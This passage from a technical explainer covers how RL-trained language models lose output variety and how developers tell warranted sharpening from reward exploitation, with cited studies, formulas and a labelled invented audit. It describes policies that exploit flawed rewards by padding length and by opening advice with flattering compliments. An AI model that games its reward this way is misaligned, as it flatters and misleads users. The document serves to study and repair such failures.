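Kendall's rank correlation between reward and length fell from 0.42 to about 0.01, while accuracy on held-out comparisons fell only from 70.1% to 69.2%. At the same average length, policies trained from Vicuna-7B, an open chat model, did better with the quality score than with an ordinary reward, provided that length was at least 210 tokens. GPT-4 was the main judge, and eight students also preferred the new policies in a smaller study. Matching length matters because GPT-4 itself favors long answers. The improvement is consistent with the ordinary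 reward having favored padding.

The separation was incomplete, however. People preferred the longer response in 66% of the test pairs. The reported accuracies imply that the ordinary reward model scored it higher in about 78% of pairs and ODIN in about 73%, so ODIN removed less than half of the excess over the human rate. One possible reason is that the extra loss mostly compared responses to different prompts, whereas a policy selects among responses to the same prompt.

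Chen and colleagues also tried raising β. This stopped responses from growing too long, but it kept the policy close to its starting point and lowered its win score. Raising β is a poor substitute for removing the flaw because it holds back every change the reward encourages, including the good ones.

One can also test the cause without training by deleting the suspected feature, such as an opening compliment, from finished responses and scoring both versions with the reward model and an independent evaluator. If only the reward model's score falls, the reward model overvalues the feature. Retraining is still needed to learn what the policy would do without that incentive.

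### Raising the temperature

Sampling at temperature T raises each next-token probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results to sum to 1. At T = 2, a token that was a million times less likely than the most likely token becomes only a thousand times less likely. The test is to raise T until the trained policy's outputs are as varied as the reference policy's, then judge quality again. If quality holds, the trained policy could still produce good alternatives. If it falls, either the alternatives were worse or the text has become less coherent, and someone should read the outputs to find out which.

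*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2025) compares the base model Qwen2.5-7B with its RL-trained version at equal output entropy. On AMC23, a set of competition problems, the base model's entropy was about 0.47 at a temperature of 0.6. The RL-trained version's entropy was 0.22 at the same temperature and reached 0.47 at 0.9. Equal entropy doesn't guarantee an equal range of answers, so for jokes or essays it is better to match the number of distinct ideas.

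Restoring diversity this way does not undo exploitation, because temperature doesn't change the ranking of outputs by probability. In the flawed case at β = 0.1, if each response is treated as a single choice, setting T = 5 turns the policy into the optimum for β = 0.5. Entropy rises from nearly zero to 0.51 nats, but the overrated emoji joke still has 85% of the probability, and the average true reward rises only from 0.50 to 0.66. At an infinite temperature, all four responses are equally likely and the average is 0.63. No temperature makes the better joke, which has a true reward of 2, the most likely response.

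*Entropy Regularization* (2026) also warns that a higher score at a fixed temperature may not mean that the model has learned anything, because sampling a sharpened model at T = 0.8 is much like sampling the original model at a lower temperature. Greedy decoding avoids the problem because temperature does not change which token ranks first. Another control is to lower the reference policy's sampling temperature until its entropy matches the trained policy's. If the two then score equally well, training may have done little more than lower the temperature.

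Raising the temperature has had mixed results. Gao and colleagues found that it often improved the mathematics scores of RL-trained models but steadily lowered those of models trained only to be confident. In *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (2026), an RL-trained Qwen3-4B solved 61.4% of 120 competition problems within 256 attempts at T = 0.6, but only 58.3% at T = 0.4 and 59.1% at T = 0.8. A hybrid that sampled from the base model wherever the two models agreed and used the RL model's top token elsewhere solved 67.5%. That is about seven more problems than the RL model solved at T = 0.6, which suggests that the base model still had some useful variety that these temperatures did not recover.

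### A worked audit

The audit below is hypothetical, and **all its numbers are invented**. A developer trains a chat model at β = 0.1. The proxy reward rises throughout training, and the developer notices that the model's replies have become much less varied. An investigator tests the model on 200 prompts of each of three kinds, counting answers with the same meaning as one answer.

| Invented result | Factual questions | Jokes | Advice |
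|---|---|---|---|
| Entropy, reference policy (nats) | 1.0 | 2.5 | 1.8 |
| Entropy, trained policy | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.7 |
| Entropy, estimated optimum | 0.1 | 1.9 | 0.6 |
| Effective sample size, from 2,000 samples | 1,000 | 600 | 100 |
| Score gap under new reward models, mean (standard deviation) | 0.60 (0.08) | 0.02 (0.15) | 0.40 (0.07) |
| Covariance of proxy and independent scores (95% interval) | Too little variation | Too little variation | −0.02 (−0.03 to −0.01) |
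| Independent score, reference policy | 55% correct | 3.4 out of 5 | 3.6 out of 5 |
| Independent score, midway checkpoint | 81% correct | 3.4 | 3.9 |
| Independent score, final policy | 96% correct | 3.4 | 3.4 |

Entropy fell on all three kinds of prompt, and it fell most on jokes. For factual questions and advice, the policy is about as narrow as its estimated optimum, so the objective explains the drop. For jokes, the objective explains only 0.6 of the 2.3 nats lost, and training caused the other 1.7.

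The seed check uses ten new reward models, each trained with a new seed and resampled labels, to compare the policy's usual answer with good alternatives from π0. They consistently score the usual answer higher for factual questions and requests for advice. For jokes, about 45% of them would reverse a typical choice. Errors of that size among equally good jokes would lower the optimum's entropy by about 0.6 nats, so noise can account for the part of the entropy drop that the objective explains.

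Only the advice still varies enough for a useful estimate of the covariance between proxy reward and expert scores. There, replies with a higher proxy reward tend to get lower expert scores.

**Independent evaluation.** Grading against an answer key confirms that factual accuracy rose. Raters who don't know which model wrote each joke find the final jokes as good as the original ones, but five requests now produce about one distinct joke, down from four. Experts with access to sources find that the advice improved until midway through training and then got worse. By the end, 85% of the advice opens with a compliment, up from 10%. Deleting the compliment lowers the proxy reward by 0.35 but not the experts' ratings.

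The verdict is warranted sharpening on factual questions, coverage loss and noise-driven choice on jokes, and exploitation on advice.

Only the independent scores distinguished the advice from the factual answers. Both had narrowed to about their optimum, and the new reward models also favored both choices, in the case of advice because they had all learned to reward compliments. If the experts had rated the final advice at 4.3, with a positive covariance and lower ratings once the compliment was removed, the investigator would have judged the sharpening on advice to be warranted. If the optimum's entropy on jokes had been 0.2 instead of 1.9, the noisy reward, not the training process, would have caused the loss of variety.

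### Repairing exploitation and noise

Exploitation calls for a better reward or an earlier stopping point. Stopping earlier takes almost no work if the developer saved checkpoints, but it can only recover the best policy reached while training on the flawed reward. In the flawed case with four responses, that policy has an average true reward of 0.76, whereas training on a corrected reward could bring the average close to 2.

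A developer can correct the reward by removing a known feature, as in ODIN, or by asking people to compare outputs from the current policy and retraining the reward model on their answers. Chen and colleagues note that retraining is expensive and relies on good ratings. It also won't help if the new raters like compliments too. After the reward is corrected, the policy should restart from π0 or an early checkpoint, because at β = 0.1 the exploited policy tells the better joke about once in 22,000 samples, so the corrected reward would almost never reinforce it.

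If noise in the reward is driving the choice between responses, the repair is to model ties and uncertainty. Developers can give annotators a "no difference" option and shrink reward gaps that are poorly estimated. Suppose real differences between jokes have a standard deviation of 0.05 and errors in the measured gap have a standard deviation of 0.15. If both are roughly normal, the best estimate of the real difference is a tenth of the measured gap (0.0025 out of 0.0025 + 0.0225). A gap of 0.2 becomes 0.02, and at β = 0.1 the higher-scoring joke is 1.2 times as likely as the other instead of 7.4 times.

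Multiplying β by ten would have the same effect on the jokes but would also weaken reliable preferences. In the audit, the reward gap between right and wrong factual answers is 0.60. On a question that the reference policy answers correctly 55% of the time, the optimal policy would answer correctly 99.8% of the time at β = 0.1 but only 69% at β = 1. Shrinking the gap only where the reward is uncertain avoids this loss.

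Warranted sharpening may need no repair, even if entropy is worryingly low. *Prioritize the Process, Not Just the Outcome* (2026) reports that a model trained with a method called RLTT had lower entropy than one trained with GRPO, but its success rate rose more with extra attempts. The paper interprets this as controlled confidence. The result seems to be reasonable evidence against collapse, though a model that applies one method unreliably can also gain a lot from extra attempts.

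### Changing the target to recover coverage

Fixing coverage loss requires changing the target distribution, or at least how training approaches it. Many researchers have tried weakening or removing the KL penalty. *SAGE* (2026) reviews this work and reports that doing so can improve coverage but often makes training unstable, which leads to reward hacking or lower accuracy on single attempts. Three other methods act more directly on the rewards of good answers.

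**Mode Anchored Reward Augmentation (MARA)**, from GX-Chen and colleagues, makes all sufficiently good responses equally likely in the optimum. The developer sets a threshold τ, and responses that score below it keep their rewards. Among the sampled responses at or above τ, the algorithm picks the one most likely under π0 as the anchor z. Every good response y then gets the reward

r(z) + β·log(π0(z)/π0(y))

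In the formula for the optimum, the new reward cancels π0(y), so every good response has the same weight, π0(z)·exp(r(z)/β). If π0 gives one correct proof fifteen times as often as another, then at β = 0.1 a bonus of 0.27 for the rarer proof makes the two equally likely. MARA also ignores score differences above the threshold, so it can remove choices driven by noise along with any real differences in that range.

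When GX-Chen and colleagues asked a model to produce either 1 or 2, many MARA runs produced both numbers about equally often and kept the correct format. Their chat experiment is less conclusive. They trained Qwen3-1.7B with one reward model and scored it with another. The average scores were 1.32 for GRPO, 1.28 for RLOO (the type of algorithm they modified), 1.45 for MARA with a reverse KL penalty and 1.60 for MARA with a forward one, each with a standard error of about 0.1. The number of distinct kinds of response rose from 3.88 with RLOO to 4.14 with reverse-KL MARA and 4.62 with forward-KL MARA, with standard errors of about 0.25. Only the forward version has a reasonably clear advantage, and diversity measured by embedding similarity did not improve.

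MARA also equalizes probability across exact texts rather than ideas, so an idea with a thousand acceptable wordings gets a thousand times the probability of an idea with only one.

**Inverse probability scaling** divides each sample's reward by how often its answer appears among the samples for the prompt, counting equivalent answers as the same. Suppose 12 of 16 samples give correct answer A, 3 give correct answer B and 1 is wrong. Each A gets 16/12, or 1.33, and each B gets 16/3, or 5.33. The average over the group is 2, so GRPO makes B more likely and A less likely. This pressure disappears when A and B are equally common and no sample is wrong. A floor on the estimated frequency prevents a single rare sample from getting an extreme reward.

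*Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* proposes this method and reports large gains on puzzles where a program can list every valid answer. The method raised the share of valid answers recovered from 16% to 44% on causal graphs and from 10% to 61% on a gene-interaction task, as well as improving results on the structure-building task described earlier. The gain depends heavily on the settings. On causal graphs, recovery ranged from 18% to 44% across group sizes and floors, with no steady pattern.

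The method is harder to apply to a learned reward model. The method's target gives each answer a share proportional to its reward, so rewards of 2 and 1 lead to shares of two thirds and one third. Adding 10 to both rewards, which makes no difference to a Bradley–Terry model, would change the shares to 12/23 and 11/23. A developer would therefore have to decide what score counts as zero. The developer would also have to decide which free-form texts count as the same answer.

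Both papers also report gains over REINVENT, an established method for generating molecules, but their results don't show which repair is better. On a task with the same name and threshold, REINVENT found about 5,400 good molecules in one paper and about one in the other, so the setups must differ substantially.

**Training toward the conditioned-on-passing distribution** keeps the reference policy's own proportions. Kruszewski and colleagues start from the target p(y), which is π0 with all failing responses removed, and reward each sampled response by

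(p(y)/π(y))^(1−α) − 1

with an upper limit of 10. Suppose the target gives a correct proof 20% of the time. At α = 0.25, the reward for that proof is 1.83 if the policy gives it 5% of the time and −0.65 if the policy gives it 80% of the time. A wrong proof always earns −1. At α = 0.999, every correct proof earns close to 0, so the method becomes almost the same as ordinary pass/fail training.

With α = 0.25, the model beat the starting model at every number of attempts from 1 to 256. It failed to prove only three theorems that the starting model could prove. The researchers tested one model on one kind of task. The method is also unstable at low α without the upper limit.

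This target wouldn't help if π0 was already too narrow. It keeps the 15-to-1 ratio between the two proofs, while MARA and inverse probability scaling both aim for 1 to 1. A small model may also be unable to combine coverage with accuracy. This happened in Dymetman's toy experiment, which gave similar results with eight random reference policies.

### Asking for variety in the prompt

Some lost outputs can be recovered without retraining. In verbalized sampling, the user asks for several responses, such as five jokes about coffee, along with their probabilities. Zhang and colleagues argue that a collapsed model gives the most typical answer to whatever request it receives. When asked for one joke, it gives a single familiar one, but the most typical answer to a request for a range of jokes contains several.

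For creative writing, they report 1.6 to 2.1 times the diversity of direct prompting, measured by embedding similarity. Most of this gain comes from asking for a list.

| Diversity score (%) | One response per request | List of five | List of five with probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poems | 11.4 | 18.3 | 21.9 |
| Stories | 22.2 | 29.6 | 34.7 |
| Jokes | 30.0 | 58.8 | 62.5 |

A plain list provides 89% of the gain for jokes, 66% for poems and 59% for stories. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) casts more doubt on the value of the probabilities. On simple questions with many answers, asking GPT-4o for all of them found 94.1% of the valid answers within a limit of 1,000, while the verbalized version found 92.2%. With Llama 8B, the plain request found 96.5% and the verbalized version 97.8%. Listing can lower quality, although Zhang and colleagues found a smaller drop in larger models.

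The prompt also helps with diagnosis. If the model lists five different good jokes, it can still produce them, and the developer may not need to retrain it. If it lists five versions of the same joke, the model itself has probably lost some of its variety. The prompt doesn't correct the reward, so a model that has learned to flatter users may offer five different pieces of flattering advice.

### What a wrong diagnosis costs

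Suppose an engineer sees the exploited policy in the flawed case, decides that it converged too early, and adds an entropy bonus with weight b. The optimum becomes proportional to

π0(y)^(β/(β+b))·exp(r(y)/(β+b))

With β = 0.1 and b = 0.4, this gives the same policy over the four responses as sampling at T = 5 above. A diversity alarm might stop firing, but the policy would still produce the overrated joke most of the time.

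The damage could be worse in a real language model, because the bonus also weakens the influence of the reference policy, here by raising π0 to the power 0.2. A garbled reply that was e⁵⁰ times less likely than a fluent one under π0 becomes only e¹⁰ times less likely, before accounting for the reward, and there are far more garbled texts than fluent ones. In Çağatan and Akgün's entropy-bonus runs, entropy rose as models overoptimized, which fits this pattern.

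The opposite mistake is to stop a sound run early because its outputs have narrowed. If a reference policy passes 10% of the time and the verifier is accurate, stopping at a policy equivalent to the optimum for β = 0.5 leaves the pass rate at 45%. Further training toward β = 0.1 could bring it close to 100%. The drop in entropy that prompted the stop would have come from removing wrong answers.

In the invented audit, returning the whole model to the midway checkpoint would raise the advice score from 3.4 to 3.9 but lower factual accuracy from 96% to 81%. It would be better to remove the reward for compliments, shrink the unreliable reward gaps between jokes, and use a method that preserves coverage on joke prompts. The reward for factual questions can stay as it is. The developer should then score the new model independently on all three kinds of prompt, because the model uses the same weights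 for all of them, so a repair for one can affect the others.
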